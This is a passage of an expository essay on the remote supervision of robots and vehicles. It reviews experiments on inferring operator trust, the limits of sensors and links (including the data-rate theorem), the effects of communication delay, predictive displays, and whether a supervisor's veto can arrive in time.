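The 84% comes from the experiment by Rindfuss and colleagues on spotting troop movements in satellite data. It used four simulated systems, two of them right 84% of the time and two 67%. At each level of reliability, one system explained its confidence in terse, robotic language and the other in natural language. Twelve people took part, seven men and five women, with an average age of about 26. After a training session, they used each system in a separate test session on a different day. Nobody told them how reliable the systems were. If they opened a classification, they saw an ordinary image, a thermal image and a set of satellite readings, which sometimes conflicted with the system's answer.

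Each session had six trials of six minutes. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider between "Not at all" and "Completely" to show how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". Twelve people each completed four sessions and gave eight reports per trial, for a total of 2,304 observations. Participants also filled in the 12-item questionnaire after each trial, and its results matched the slider reports fairly closely.

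The researchers wanted to predict the slider's position without asking participants. They recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen level. They also logged behaviour, including the share of classifications that participants opened or ignored, how long they spent reviewing them, and how often they agreed with the system. Together with answers to personality and background surveys, these measures gave 680 candidate predictors. A statistical procedure selected about 320 on average, and a linear regression combined these into an estimate of trust.

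To test the model, the researchers held back one trial in six from every session and fitted the model to the rest, repeating this with ten different random splits. On the held-back trials, the model's average Q² was 0.64. Q² measures how much of the variation in trust a model predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The typical error was 13% of the slider's length. Predictions were worst for the people whose trust swung most sharply.

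That is a good result for participants whose data was used to train the model. But when the researchers held back all the data from one person, its predictions became worse, which they attribute to large differences between individuals. They give no figure for the drop, but it means an employer could not measure a new operator's trust just by fitting her with the sensors. Some of the 0.64 may even come from differences between participants that let the model tell them apart. Some reported steadily high trust and others steadily low trust, and with only 12 people, a few survey answers could be enough to distinguish them.

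The experiment did not vary distance or delay. Participants all had the same kind of screen, the same information and the same chance to disagree, so the results cannot show whether people trust or rely on a machine more as separation grows. Other experiments have varied delay and measured trust. This one offers encouraging evidence that a model can estimate trust during remote supervision for known individuals.

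Members of the same research group have tried the idea on a simulated robot arm. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students oversaw the arm while it supposedly stowed equipment on the International Space Station. Its placements were 90% or 30% accurate, and the students could move a slider at any time to report their trust. The researchers fitted a separate model for each student to infer trust from brain activity. Measures of how activity in distant brain regions rose and fell together predicted trust better than measures of signal strength alone.

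The group returned to the satellite task in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026). The study tested ten people at the University of California, Davis, and estimated their trust using only electrical brain activity, recorded from 62 electrodes. Participants also reported their trust every 30 seconds. The new model treated trust as a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reports, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also tracked trust over time and 0.36 for one that treated every moment separately. However, the new model's typical error was not significantly smaller than that of the simpler tracking model.

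Some people's trust swung up and down within a trial, while others' drifted or hardly moved. Reported trust covered 76% of the slider's range in one trial and only 15% in another. Trust tended to be higher when reliability was higher and explanations were fuller, though not for everyone.

Qin and colleagues again tested the model on held-back trials from people whose other trials had been used to train it, so their results do not show how well it would work for new operators. They also estimated trust after the fact, using brain activity from both earlier and later in the trial, and a live system would not have the later data. They accept that slider reports are not an objective record of trust, and recommend that future studies combine them with records of when people rely on the machine and when they intervene.

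## What a remote supervisor cannot see

The first premise of the argument that remote supervisors must rely on their machines is that the machine has more information about its situation than the supervisor. That was true when Perseverance met the rock, which nobody on Earth had seen. Whether it is true in other cases depends on where information is lost. The supervisor learns of an event near the machine only if the sensors detect it, the link has room for the data, the software selects the data for sending, the display shows the event and the supervisor notices it.

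A remote supervisor develops situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A controller watching a delivery robot's video might see a ball roll into the road, realise that children are playing nearby, and expect one of them to run after it. If the picture is too blurred, she misses the ball. If she switched to this robot a second ago and does not know that it is outside a school, she may see the ball but not realise that children are nearby.

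Researchers commonly say that distance harms situation awareness. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, write that an operator's awareness of a remote place can suffer because she is not there. Mutzenich (2022), who studied remote operators helping automated vehicles that get stuck, thinks they are inevitably less aware than someone inside the vehicle. Both compare the supervisor with a person on the spot. Explaining why supervisors depend on automation requires comparing them with the machine, and that comparison can give a different result.

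### What the sensors miss

People who handle search robots compare the camera view to looking through a "soda straw", a complaint that *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination* connects with a more general "keyhole effect". A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a sixth of the horizon. Someone standing in the robot's place could glance over her shoulder, and would notice movement at the edge of her vision without trying. The remote operator has to turn the camera and then remember what it no longer shows.

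A single camera also loses depth and scale. A 20-centimetre hole one metre away fills as much of the picture as a two-metre gap ten metres away, so an operator can easily misjudge whether the robot will fit through. Gomer (2007), in *Radial Outflow in Teleoperation*, investigated movement as a possible remedy. As a camera advances, the picture spreads outwards from its centre, and near things spread fastest. If the robot moves forward half a metre, an object initially one metre away doubles in apparent size, while one initially ten metres away grows by about 5%. Stone, Schnieders and Zhong (2020), in *Perception Effects in Ground Robotic Tele-Operation*, treated scale, distance and orientation as separate problems and tested an aid for each.

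A remote supervisor often cannot hear or feel the vehicle at all. A driver on board feels a wheel slip and hears a motor strain before any instrument registers a fault. When seaweed wrapped round the unmanned boat's propeller, a crew on board might have heard the engine labouring long before anyone on shore knew of a problem.

Poor sensors support the argument for relying on automation less than they seem to, because the machine has to use them too. A robot with one narrow camera cannot detect what is behind it any more than its supervisor can. She may even interpret the same picture better, since she knows what a school is. The machine has the advantage only where it has measurements that she does not receive or cannot use, such as the load on each wheel or a laser scan of the ground. Otherwise, poor sensors make both of them more likely to be wrong and give her no particular reason to leave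 the decision to the machine.

### What the link can carry

The link limits only what the supervisor can see, so any loss on it widens the gap between her view and the machine's. Distance is a poor guide to the size of that loss. A robot 50 metres away under a collapsed building can be harder to supervise than a satellite hundreds of kilometres overhead. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, point out that thick concrete or rubble can severely limit wireless bandwidth, and that a cable can get tangled.

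How well informed a supervisor is depends on how predictable the surroundings are as well as on how much data the link can carry. A satellite passing over a ground station has a clear path to the antenna, and it moves through nearly empty space along an orbit that its controllers can calculate in advance, so they need few measurements to know where it is. The robot could encounter a stairwell or a person within the next metre.

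Control theory can specify exactly how much information a remote person or computer needs just to keep a machine stable. Suppose a machine drifts from its intended position, and the error doubles every second unless corrected. If the controller knows only that the error lies within a range one metre wide, that range will be two metres wide a second later. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can indicate which half contains the error. This narrows the range back to one metre, and the controller can aim its correction at the middle of that half. One bit per second is therefore just enough to offset the doubling.

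One bit per second leaves no capacity to correct fresh disturbances. If gusts of wind add ten centimetres to the range every second, the range is 1.05 metres wide after the first second, 1.10 metres after the next, and keeps growing without limit. If the machine can send one of three messages each second, which is about 1.6 bits, the controller can divide the range by three. The range then shrinks to ten centimetres and stays there.

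The general result is the data-rate theorem. If an error multiplies by a factor *a* in each step, and *a* is greater than one, a controller can keep it bounded only if the link carries on average *R* bits per step, where

*R* > log₂ *a*.

If an error doubles each second, the link must carry just over one bit per second, because log₂ 2 is 1. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) determined how many messages the machine needs if it must choose from the same number at every step. The minimum is *a*, the factor by which the error grows each step, rounded down to a whole number, plus one. An error that doubles needs three possible messages, while one that grows by less than a factor of two needs two, or one bit per step.

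Most machines can go wrong in several ways at once. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the formula for this case, which they credit to Nair and Evans:

*R* > Σ log₂ |*ηᵢ*|, summed over every *ηᵢ* of magnitude one or more.

Each *ηᵢ* is an eigenvalue of the system, the factor by which one pattern of error multiplies in a step if nothing corrects it. If a machine has three such patterns, with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.8, the first two need 1 and about 0.58 bits per step, so the link must carry more than about 1.58 bits per step. The third needs none because it dies away by itself.

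Keeping the doubling error in check takes far less information than understanding a scene. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, enough to control the error for about three months. Even a space link of 500 bits per second could, in theory, stabilise hundreds of machines with this error at once.

The theorem gives only the minimum needed to keep an error bounded, and a controller needs more than that to keep the error small. It also assumes a linear system, one in which doubling the error doubles its effect. Real robots are nonlinear, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for nonlinear systems, holding a machine at one point, keeping it within a region and recovering it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*,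 a noisy link must still deliver log₂ *a* bits reliably, and even then very large errors may occur occasionally.

Dropouts can matter more than a low data rate. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extended the theorem to links whose capacity varies at random. In the extreme case, each transmission either delivers a measurement in unlimited detail or fails completely. The error doubles each second it goes uncorrected, so its square quadruples. If the link loses a fraction *p* of the measurements, the average squared error stays bounded only if 4*p* is less than one. A link that loses a quarter or more of them cannot meet this condition, however detailed the rest are, because the squared error grows during a run of losses at least as fast as longer runs become rare. A robot under rubble may well have a link that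 bad. Its designers can avoid the problem by putting the computer that balances and steers it on board, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967.

A machine can send its answer to "Is anyone in this room?" in one bit, whereas a picture of the room that would let the supervisor judge for herself may take millions. An engineer working with a low-bandwidth link therefore has good reason to send only the answer. The supervisor then knows what the machine concluded but has little means of checking it.

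### When the machine selects the evidence

A compromise is for the machine to send only the pictures that its software classifies as important. Suppose a robot searches 100 rooms in a damaged building and sends a picture whenever it detects a person. Ten of the rooms contain one person each. The software detects eight of those people and mistakes a coat or a heap of bedding for a person in five other rooms, so the supervisor receives 13 pictures. If she reads every picture correctly, she rejects the five false alarms and sends rescuers to the eight people. But she doesn't see the two people the software missed, because the robot sent no pictures of their rooms.

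An operator who checks a search robot's alerts relies on pictures chosen by the same software she is checking. She can recognise a false alarm from the picture sent with it, but when the software misses a person, it sends her no picture. After a month of searches, she could work out that about eight in 13 of the robot's alerts are genuine, but not what share of people it finds, which matters most to anyone still in the building. The same problem arises when software shows an operator only three vehicles out of a thousand.

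The remedy is to give the supervisor evidence that the software did not select. For example, the robot could also send pictures of ten rooms picked at random from the 87 it judged to be empty. In one search, these pictures would have only about a 22% chance of revealing at least one of the two missed people. Over 50 similar searches, though, the supervisor could expect to discover 11 or 12 misses, enough for a rough estimate of how often the robot overlooks someone. A second camera that the software does not control would also help, as would a fixed rule such as sending every tenth picture. All of these methods use bandwidth. With the random sample, the robot sends 23 pictures instead of 13.

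### What the display shows and what the supervisor notices

A display of genuine pictures can still mislead if it shows an old one as current. If a video link stalls and the screen holds the last frame, a frozen view of an empty road looks just like a live one.

Even with a perfect link, a supervisor can see an outdated view when one machine scouts for another. If a drone flies 600 metres ahead of a ground vehicle that travels at two metres per second, the vehicle reaches each spot five minutes after the drone filmed it. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, had 33 people supervise such a pair in video simulations, in which the drone's picture conflicted with the vehicle's sensors half the time. Conflict made the participants more likely to take manual control, though it did not significantly lengthen their decisions. They still valued the drone's view for its overview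 of the route. Andersson and Othman recommend an indicator of the time difference between the two views. This seems worthwhile, since a timestamp needs only a few bits and can alert the supervisor that the scene may have changed, though it cannot show how.

A supervisor can also miss information that does reach the screen. People often fail to notice a change in a scene if an interruption hides the moment it happens, which psychologists call change blindness. A link that freezes and then jumps ahead creates many such interruptions. In 2023 researchers at NASA presented a machine-learning system intended to combat change blindness in remote operations. Such a system may well help, but it adds a second machine that selects what to bring to the supervisor's attention, and its misses are as hard to notice as the search robot's.

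Automation itself can reduce what a supervisor takes in. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Mica Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She attributes this partly to the difference between doing a task and passively watching it. The loss does not depend on distance, since a driver in a self-driving car can lose track of traffic that is in full view.

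However, some evidence suggests that automation can improve a remote operator's awareness. *Human robot teaming in urban search and rescue* (2015) compared two conditions in a simulated search, one imitating a remotely controlled robot and the other an intelligent one. People performed better and had higher situation awareness with the intelligent robot, probably because steering through a narrow camera view takes attention away from the surroundings. If so, automation could improve an operator's awareness when it takes over the steering but reduce it when it takes over watching the surroundings.

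### Two field studies

*Moonlight in Miami* (2004), by Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues, describes how operators struggled with the camera view during a 16-hour disaster-response drill in Miami. Five operators took turns driving teleoperated robots through the site, in runs that averaged less than 15 minutes. They spent more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. The robots stood still 49% of the time, and about half of what the operators said concerned perceiving or making sense of what was in front of them. Only 16% of their statements described the state of the environment or connected what they saw with something they already knew, although a search depends on this.

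The researchers partly blamed fatigue, but thought the operators also lacked a mental model of how a robot "sees". The operators made up for this by talking to their teammates. Operators with better situation awareness talked more about search strategy and where the robot was. In a thesis on the same drill, Burke (2004) concluded that robot-assisted search is a job for a team.

Five operators in one drill are a small sample, and an operator whose robot is stationary may be looking carefully rather than lost. The study is still good evidence that working through a camera makes a scene hard to understand, even for people a short distance away. It cannot show that the machine had more information than the operator, because these robots made no decisions of their own and the operator's partial understanding of the rubble was the best anyone had.

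For *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human–Robot Interaction* (2007), Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen observed a science team in the United States that used a rover to look for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the rover had little autonomy, misunderstandings arose mainly because the scientists lacked information about its surroundings. As it became more autonomous, they had more trouble working out why it had done what it did.

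A scientist who receives a picture of bare sand from a simple rover may wonder whether a hill blocked the view, but if the rover is more autonomous, she may also wonder whether its software selected the sand as the target. A better camera might show whether a hill was in the way, but it would do little to explain the software's selection. Stubbs and her colleagues followed one team and one rover, so other changes during the project could have contributed to this shift. If the pattern is general, though, giving a machine more autonomy leaves its operators short of information about its decisions rather than about its surroundings.

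### Displays that explain the machine

One objection is that engineers can fix this shortage with transparent displays, which show the machine's reasoning and plans as well as its current state. An ordinary robot display might show "path clear", while a transparent one might add that the laser has detected nothing within five metres. A supervisor who knows that lasers can miss glass would then have reason to suspect a glass door.

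In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested the idea for the US Army Research Laboratory. Forty-five students monitored a simulated ground vehicle that moved along a set path, and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw the terrain features that explained its behaviour. A third saw all of this, plus the vehicle's predicted future state and how uncertain that prediction was. The researchers expected situation awareness to rise with each addition.

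Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose over the session in the middle group only. The awareness results do not support the conclusion in the report's abstract that transparent displays have the potential to improve situation awareness as well as trust. With 45 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But a display that raises trust without improving understanding could make calibration worse, because the supervisor would trust the machine more but be no better at telling when it was wrong.

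Transparency cannot entirely remove the circularity either, because the explanation comes from the same machine. A supervisor can use the explanation to spot bad reasoning from the evidence the machine has, but it helps much less when the machine never detected something important, unless the supervisor knows what its sensors tend to miss, as with the glass door.

### When the supervisor has more information

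A stronger objection is that a remote supervisor sometimes knows more than the machine on site. A remote centre can combine maps, weather reports, emergency calls and data from many machines, while each machine has little beyond its own sensors. A rescue coordinator may know that a dam upstream has just opened its gates, while a robot by the river can detect only dry ground.

A remote operator can sometimes judge even the ground just ahead of a robot better than the robot can. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, 23 people guided a simulated robot through a maze, seeing it only on a screen. The robot navigated with a laser scanner. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the scanner's measurements, which impaired the robot's navigation but didn't affect the operators' video. In another part, they distracted the operators by asking them to compare pictures of rotated objects.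 Chiou and colleagues report that letting operators switch between driving the robot themselves and having it navigate can, in some circumstances, outperform either method alone. The operators were equally remote throughout, but whether they or the robot had better information changed from one part of the maze to another.

Whether a machine or its remote supervisor is better informed varies with the decision, even for the same machine. Perseverance had better information about the rock, but its engineers had better information about the ground far ahead. Much depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. A street map is useful for months and a warning about a dam for hours, so a remote centre can collect this kind of information and be better informed than any of its machines. The position of a pedestrian in front of a delivery robot is out of date within a second, and more sources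 won't help a supervisor whose picture is older than that.

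## Delay and the time left to intervene

The second premise of the argument that remote supervisors must rely on their machines is that information reaches them late and their responses reach the machine later still. Every link has some delay, but it matters only if something changes in the meantime. A controller whose video runs one second behind can steer a delivery robot around a parked car, but she cannot stop it for a cyclist who swerves in front of it half a second before they collide.

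### Signal delay, contact gaps and old plans

Signal delay makes every message late but doesn't stop messages from arriving. Light takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and equipment can add much more. Planners for NASA's Artemis lunar missions first expected a round trip of at most four seconds. They later raised the estimate to between six and eight because NASA had designed its Deep Space Network of antennas for distant probes with slower links, according to *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024). Distance accounts for less than half of the revised estimate.

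During a contact gap, no messages get through. Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, describes the resulting choice for spacecraft orbiting the Earth. A single ground station can reach a spacecraft directly with no significant delay, but only for a fraction of each orbit. Relay satellites can maintain contact throughout the orbit but may add a delay, for which he allowed up to two seconds. If a spacecraft is out of contact for 80 minutes in every 90, a fault at a random moment has an eight in nine chance of occurring when nobody can reach it, and the average wait for the next contact is then 40 minutes. For most faults, a supervisor would do better with the relay, even with a two-second delay.

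Even with a perfect link, a supervisor's decisions can also be out of date if she made them long before the machine carries them out. Suppose a farmer programs a drone at eight in the morning to survey a field at noon, and a neighbour parks a crane there at eleven. The route is now wrong. The farmer can still cancel the flight if she is standing by the field with a stop button, but not if the drone flies during a contact gap. Rover teams face both problems as well as signal delay, because they plan a day's driving in advance for a machine that is often out of contact and minutes away by radio.

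### The limit on continuous control

Steering is a continuous series of small corrections, and delay limits how quickly a person can make them. Engineers estimate this limit with the crossover model, a simple description of how people control vehicles. In its most basic form, the operator moves the machine back towards its intended path at a speed proportional to the error she sees. If *e*(*t*) is the error at time *t*, *k* is how strongly she corrects it, and *T* is the total delay, including her own reaction time, then

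d*e*/d*t* = −*k* *e*(*t* − *T*).

If *k* is 0.5 per second, an operator who sees a one-metre error moves the machine back at half a metre per second. Without delay, the error would shrink to zero however strongly she corrected it. But a delayed picture still shows an error after the machine has returned to its path, so she keeps correcting and pushes the machine off the path on the other side.

When the delay equals a quarter of a cycle, the operator's corrections can keep the machine swinging from side to side indefinitely. Suppose the machine is crossing its intended path from left to right. The operator sees it where it was a quarter of a cycle ago, at its furthest left, so she steers right as hard as she ever does, although the machine is already heading right and needs no push. Half a cycle later she makes the same mistake in the other direction.

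A full cycle is 2π radians, so a quarter of one is π/2. A swing with a frequency of *ω* radians per second covers a quarter of a cycle during the delay if *ωT* = π/2. For the swing to keep a steady size, the equation also requires *k* = *ω*. The loop is therefore stable only if

*k* < π/(2*T*).

In this model, *k* is also the crossover frequency, above which the operator's corrections are smaller than the errors that prompt them. She therefore cannot correct a disturbance that cycles faster than once every 4*T* seconds (π/(2*T*) radians per second).

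| Machine | Total delay *T* | Highest frequency | Fastest cycle she can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby robot (reaction time only) | 0.3 seconds | 5.2 radians per second | 1.2 seconds |
| Vehicle on the Moon (2.6 seconds plus reaction time) | 2.9 seconds | 0.54 radians per second | 11.6 seconds |
| Rover on Mars (20-minute round trip) | 1,200 seconds | 0.0013 radians per second | 80 minutes |

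These figures overstate what an operator can do, because a loop right at the limit never settles. An operator who corrects half as strongly, to leave a margin, can handle only cycles twice as long. She could keep a vehicle on the Moon from drifting slowly off course but could not steady one that rocked every five seconds. With a vehicle on Mars, she could respond to a battery that was losing charge over several hours but could not steer in the ordinary sense.

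The results of an early NASA-funded experiment agree with the formula. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), an engineering student turned a knob to keep a line on a screen aligned with a moving target. The target's path combined four waves, which at half speed took about 7.5, 9.5, 12 and 32 seconds per cycle. With a three-second lag and a 0.3-second reaction time, the shortest cycle the operator could correct would be about 13 seconds by the formula, so three of the four waves were too fast. In that condition the line ended up almost half a cycle behind the target, moving left when the target moved right, which Adams called "absolutely out of control".

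In another version of the task, this student and a second one saw the target's position without delay, and only their own line was late. They could steer along with the target, lagging it by little more than their reaction time, but still had to wait to see how well they had done. The limit therefore applies to errors that an operator has to see before she can correct them. A driver who sees a bend well ahead can send the steering command early. In the lunar driving study, operators with an eight-second delay planned their turns about 12 seconds ahead. They had no warning when a wheel slipped on a slope, and even with a four-second delay, reacting to a slip was "nearly impossible".

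### The price of waiting

An operator can escape the limit by not controlling the machine continuously. In the move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell observed, the machine is at rest while the operator waits for the picture, so her late corrections cannot build up into a swing. Ferrell found that he could accurately predict how long a job would take under delay from trials without any. The reasoning is roughly that

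time with delay = *t*₀ + *N*(*D* + *r*),

where *t*₀ is the time without delay, *N* is the number of times the operator has to stop and check, *D* is the round-trip delay and *r* is her reaction time. A 20-second job with five checks would take about 34 seconds on the Moon, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With a 20-minute round trip to Mars, it would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Pennington's own experiment shows that people can stay accurate despite a delay. Four people used a simulated robot arm to insert a probe into a series of holes, with delays of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. They gave up continuous control once the delay reached 0.25 seconds. The time they took rose linearly with the delay, but their alignment was no worse. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, and nothing in the task moved while they waited.

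The same pattern appears when people drive. Litaker and colleagues had eight engineers drive a simulated lunar vehicle along six short routes, seeing the ground through one camera. The vehicle had no automatic hazard detection. When the researchers added a four-second delay, average speed fell from 3.24 to 2.56 kilometres per hour. Average speed while moving fell only from 3.80 to 3.55, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the slowdown came from standing still, which took an average of 190 seconds per run instead of 69. Five of the eight drivers used a start-stop strategy, and the group braked 3,873 times, compared with 453 without the delay.

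With the delay, drivers hit rocks about as often as they did without it (959 contacts compared with 861), but their workload ratings rose from 54 to 68 out of 100. Everyone drove without the delay first, so practice may have hidden some of the delay's effect.

Two operators later averaged 2.03 kilometres per hour with a six-second delay and 1.76 with an eight-second delay. They had different routes, more training and a display that predicted the vehicle's path, so their speeds cannot be combined with the two earlier ones to show how delay alone affects speed.

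Delay seems to slow searching more than it slows following a route. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 trials in which two people used a small rover to look for painted rocks. Searches took 150% longer with a delay of 2.6 seconds than with 0.4 seconds or less. The lunar drivers had a longer delay, four seconds, but their total driving time increased by only about 50%. Two people are too few for a reliable figure, but the formula may explain the difference. A driver on a marked route can go some way between checks, while someone searching has to keep turning the camera, looking and choosing where to go next. Searching therefore has a larger *N*, so each extra second of delay adds more to the total time.

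### When people cannot or do not wait

Operators can wait for delayed feedback only if the task allows it. Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, had people guide a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, as a stand-in for remote surgery. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, people alternated between moving and pausing, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the researchers imposed a pace that ruled out pausing, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

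Drivers sometimes fail to slow down even when they could. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people steer a simulated car through a double lane change between rows of cones. Each person drove five times at each of seven delays, from 0 to 900 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that performance held up to 300 milliseconds. Their statistical comparisons would support a slightly higher limit, because steering was significantly less accurate than with no delay at 500 milliseconds but not at 400. At 900 milliseconds, the average error was nearly four times as large as with no delay.

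The drivers took longer to complete the course as the delay grew to 300 milliseconds. At the longest delays they sped up, and at 900 milliseconds they crossed the measured stretch in an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 without delay. Some went so far off the track that there were no cones near them to hit. Lim and colleagues think that drivers who could no longer control the car gave up on safety and just tried to reach the end. A crash in a simulator is harmless, so drivers on a real road might well brake instead. Still, a designer should not count on people to drive more carefully when the link is bad.

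The critical delay in these studies ranges from a quarter of a second to two seconds, and none found a universal threshold. How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on how quickly the task goes wrong, as the crossover model predicts, and on what the operator loses by pausing. A car changing lanes at speed goes wrong sooner than a slow arm tracing a line. Pennington's participants probably began pausing so early because they lost only time by doing so, and he had told them that time mattered less.

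### Predictive displays

Adams also worked out what operators have to do in their heads under delay. When the one-way delay is the same in each direction, the operator sees the machine as it was one such delay ago, and a command she sends now will take effect one such delay from now. To choose the right command, she must start from the old picture and add the effect of every command she sent during the last round trip. A predictive display does this calculation for her and draws the result over the delayed video, for example as an outline of the vehicle in its predicted position. The outline moves as soon as she touches the controls.

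*Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) reports an early test of such an aid by engineers at Stanford University. They tested it on 30 people, with a 2.6-second delay and speeds of two to five miles per hour.

In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues measured how much of the lost time such displays can recover. Twelve students drove a real rover through an obstacle course with a three-second delay. One display drew the rover's predicted position on the delayed video, and another cropped and stretched the video to imitate the current view. Each closed at least half the gap in typical completion time between delayed and live video. The students always drove with live video last, when they had the most practice, so the displays may have recovered a larger share of the time lost to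 delay itself. But neither display helped them keep further from the obstacles, and both relied on the ground being flat.

Predictive displays can lose their benefit on slippery ground. *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions* (Luz, Silva and Ventura, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 people used a simulated robot to find five numbered boxes, also with a three-second delay. The robot's wheels often lost their grip. People were not significantly faster with a predictive display than with plain delayed video, and their paths were 29% longer, which suggests that they overshot more often. They averaged 11.1 collisions with the display and 8.6 with plain video, though that difference could be chance. Luz and colleagues think that people drove more cautiously without the display, and that with it they often trusted a prediction that did not account for slipping.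 By the time they noticed a slip, it was often too late to avoid a collision.

The error in a vehicle's predicted position grows with the delay. Suppose a vehicle is commanded to move at 0.7 metres per second, but its wheels slip and it covers 10% less ground. After three seconds, the predicted position is 21 centimetres too far forward, which may not matter. After eight seconds, it is 56 centimetres too far forward, enough to put a wheel over the edge of a crater. After 20 minutes of driving, the error would be 84 metres. Each new picture corrects the error up to the moment it was taken, but it arrives with the same delay as the last one.

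More fundamentally, the software can predict only what follows from the old picture and the operator's own commands. If a person steps in front of the robot two seconds after the camera took the picture, the software cannot add that person to the display. Prediction is also harder when the machine is acting by itself, because the supervisor's computer has few commands to work from and would have to forecast the machine's choices, which depend on sensor readings that have not arrived yet. Predictive displays therefore help people who steer a machine more than people who supervise one.

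The other remedy is to give the robot more control of the steering. Luz and colleagues also tested an interface in which people moved a virtual copy of the robot on the screen and the real robot navigated to it by itself. Collisions fell to an average of 3.7, less than half the number with plain video, even though the arena contained obstacles that the robot's laser could not detect. This is good evidence for putting the fast control loop on board the robot, as Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed in 1967. But participants still took about as long to finish, partly because the robot's navigation also handled slipping poorly. Some also forgot about the delay because the copy responded instantly, and were frustrated when the robot did not.

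Automation can speed up remote driving without making it safer. *The Effects of Gain Adaptation for QoS Deterioration in Internet-based Teleoperation* (2003), a master's thesis from North Carolina State University, compared manual and automation-assisted driving of a simulated rover on a slalom course. Each person used one kind of control and drove with no delay, a constant delay and a random delay. Assisted driving was fastest under every condition and people found it less work, but it also led to the most collisions. Because automation improved safety in Luz and colleagues' experiment but speed in this one, an engineer who wants to offset a delay by adding automation should check what the automation improves.

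### When a veto arrives in time

A supervisor on the loop does not have to steer. She has to notice one problem and send one command, so the limit on continuous control does not apply to her. Her veto works if

*d* + *n* + *c* + *u* < *W*.

Here *d* is the time the signal takes to come down from the machine, *n* the time the operator takes to notice the problem, *c* the time she takes to decide, and *u* the time her command takes to go up. *W* is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of an unwanted action until the last moment when a command could still stop it. The window closes before the harm occurs. If a vehicle needs half a metre to stop, for example, the window closes when it is half a metre from the edge.

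Suppose a lunar vehicle is driving itself at 0.7 metres per second and turns towards a crater six metres away. It needs half a metre to stop, so the supervisor's command must arrive before it has travelled 5.5 metres, which takes 7.9 seconds. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice the turn and one second to decide. If the only other delay is the 1.3 seconds the signal takes to travel each way at the speed of light, the command arrives after 5.1 seconds, with almost three seconds to spare.

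A slower network can prevent the supervisor from intervening in time, even if the distance to the Moon stays the same. If the round trip takes eight seconds, the total becomes 4 + 1.5 + 1 + 4, or 10.5 seconds, and the vehicle goes over the edge almost two seconds before the command arrives.

She could regain her veto by slowing the vehicle. At 0.5 metres per second, the window is 11 seconds, so the same command would arrive with half a second to spare. This is one reason to base a machine's top speed on the delay. With an eight-second delay, the operators in the lunar study generally chose cruising speeds of 1 to 1.5 kilometres per hour, or about 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second.

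One of their manoeuvres shows the danger of operating without that margin. The vehicle was stuck on the rim of a small crater, and the operator briefly opened the throttle to free it. An astronaut in the simulation was standing four or five metres ahead. If the vehicle had shot forward at one metre per second, it would have reached the astronaut within five seconds. The operator's stop command would have arrived at least eight seconds after the vehicle began to move, because the picture had to reach Earth before the operator could react.

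The third premise, that some decisions cannot wait, is therefore true, but it applies to on-site supervisors as well as remote ones. In the crater example, a person needs 2.5 seconds to notice and decide. If the window is two seconds, no link is fast enough, and even a person sitting in the vehicle would be too late. Operators of some air-defence systems have windows nearly that short, though they may be only metres from the equipment.

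Dividing attention among robots can also delay a supervisor's response more than distance does. Suppose a supervisor watches ten robots in turn, looking at each for six seconds a minute. If a robot goes wrong just after she looks away, she won't see it for 54 seconds, about 20 times as long as a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. A faster link would hardly help, but an alarm might, if the robot can detect the problem.

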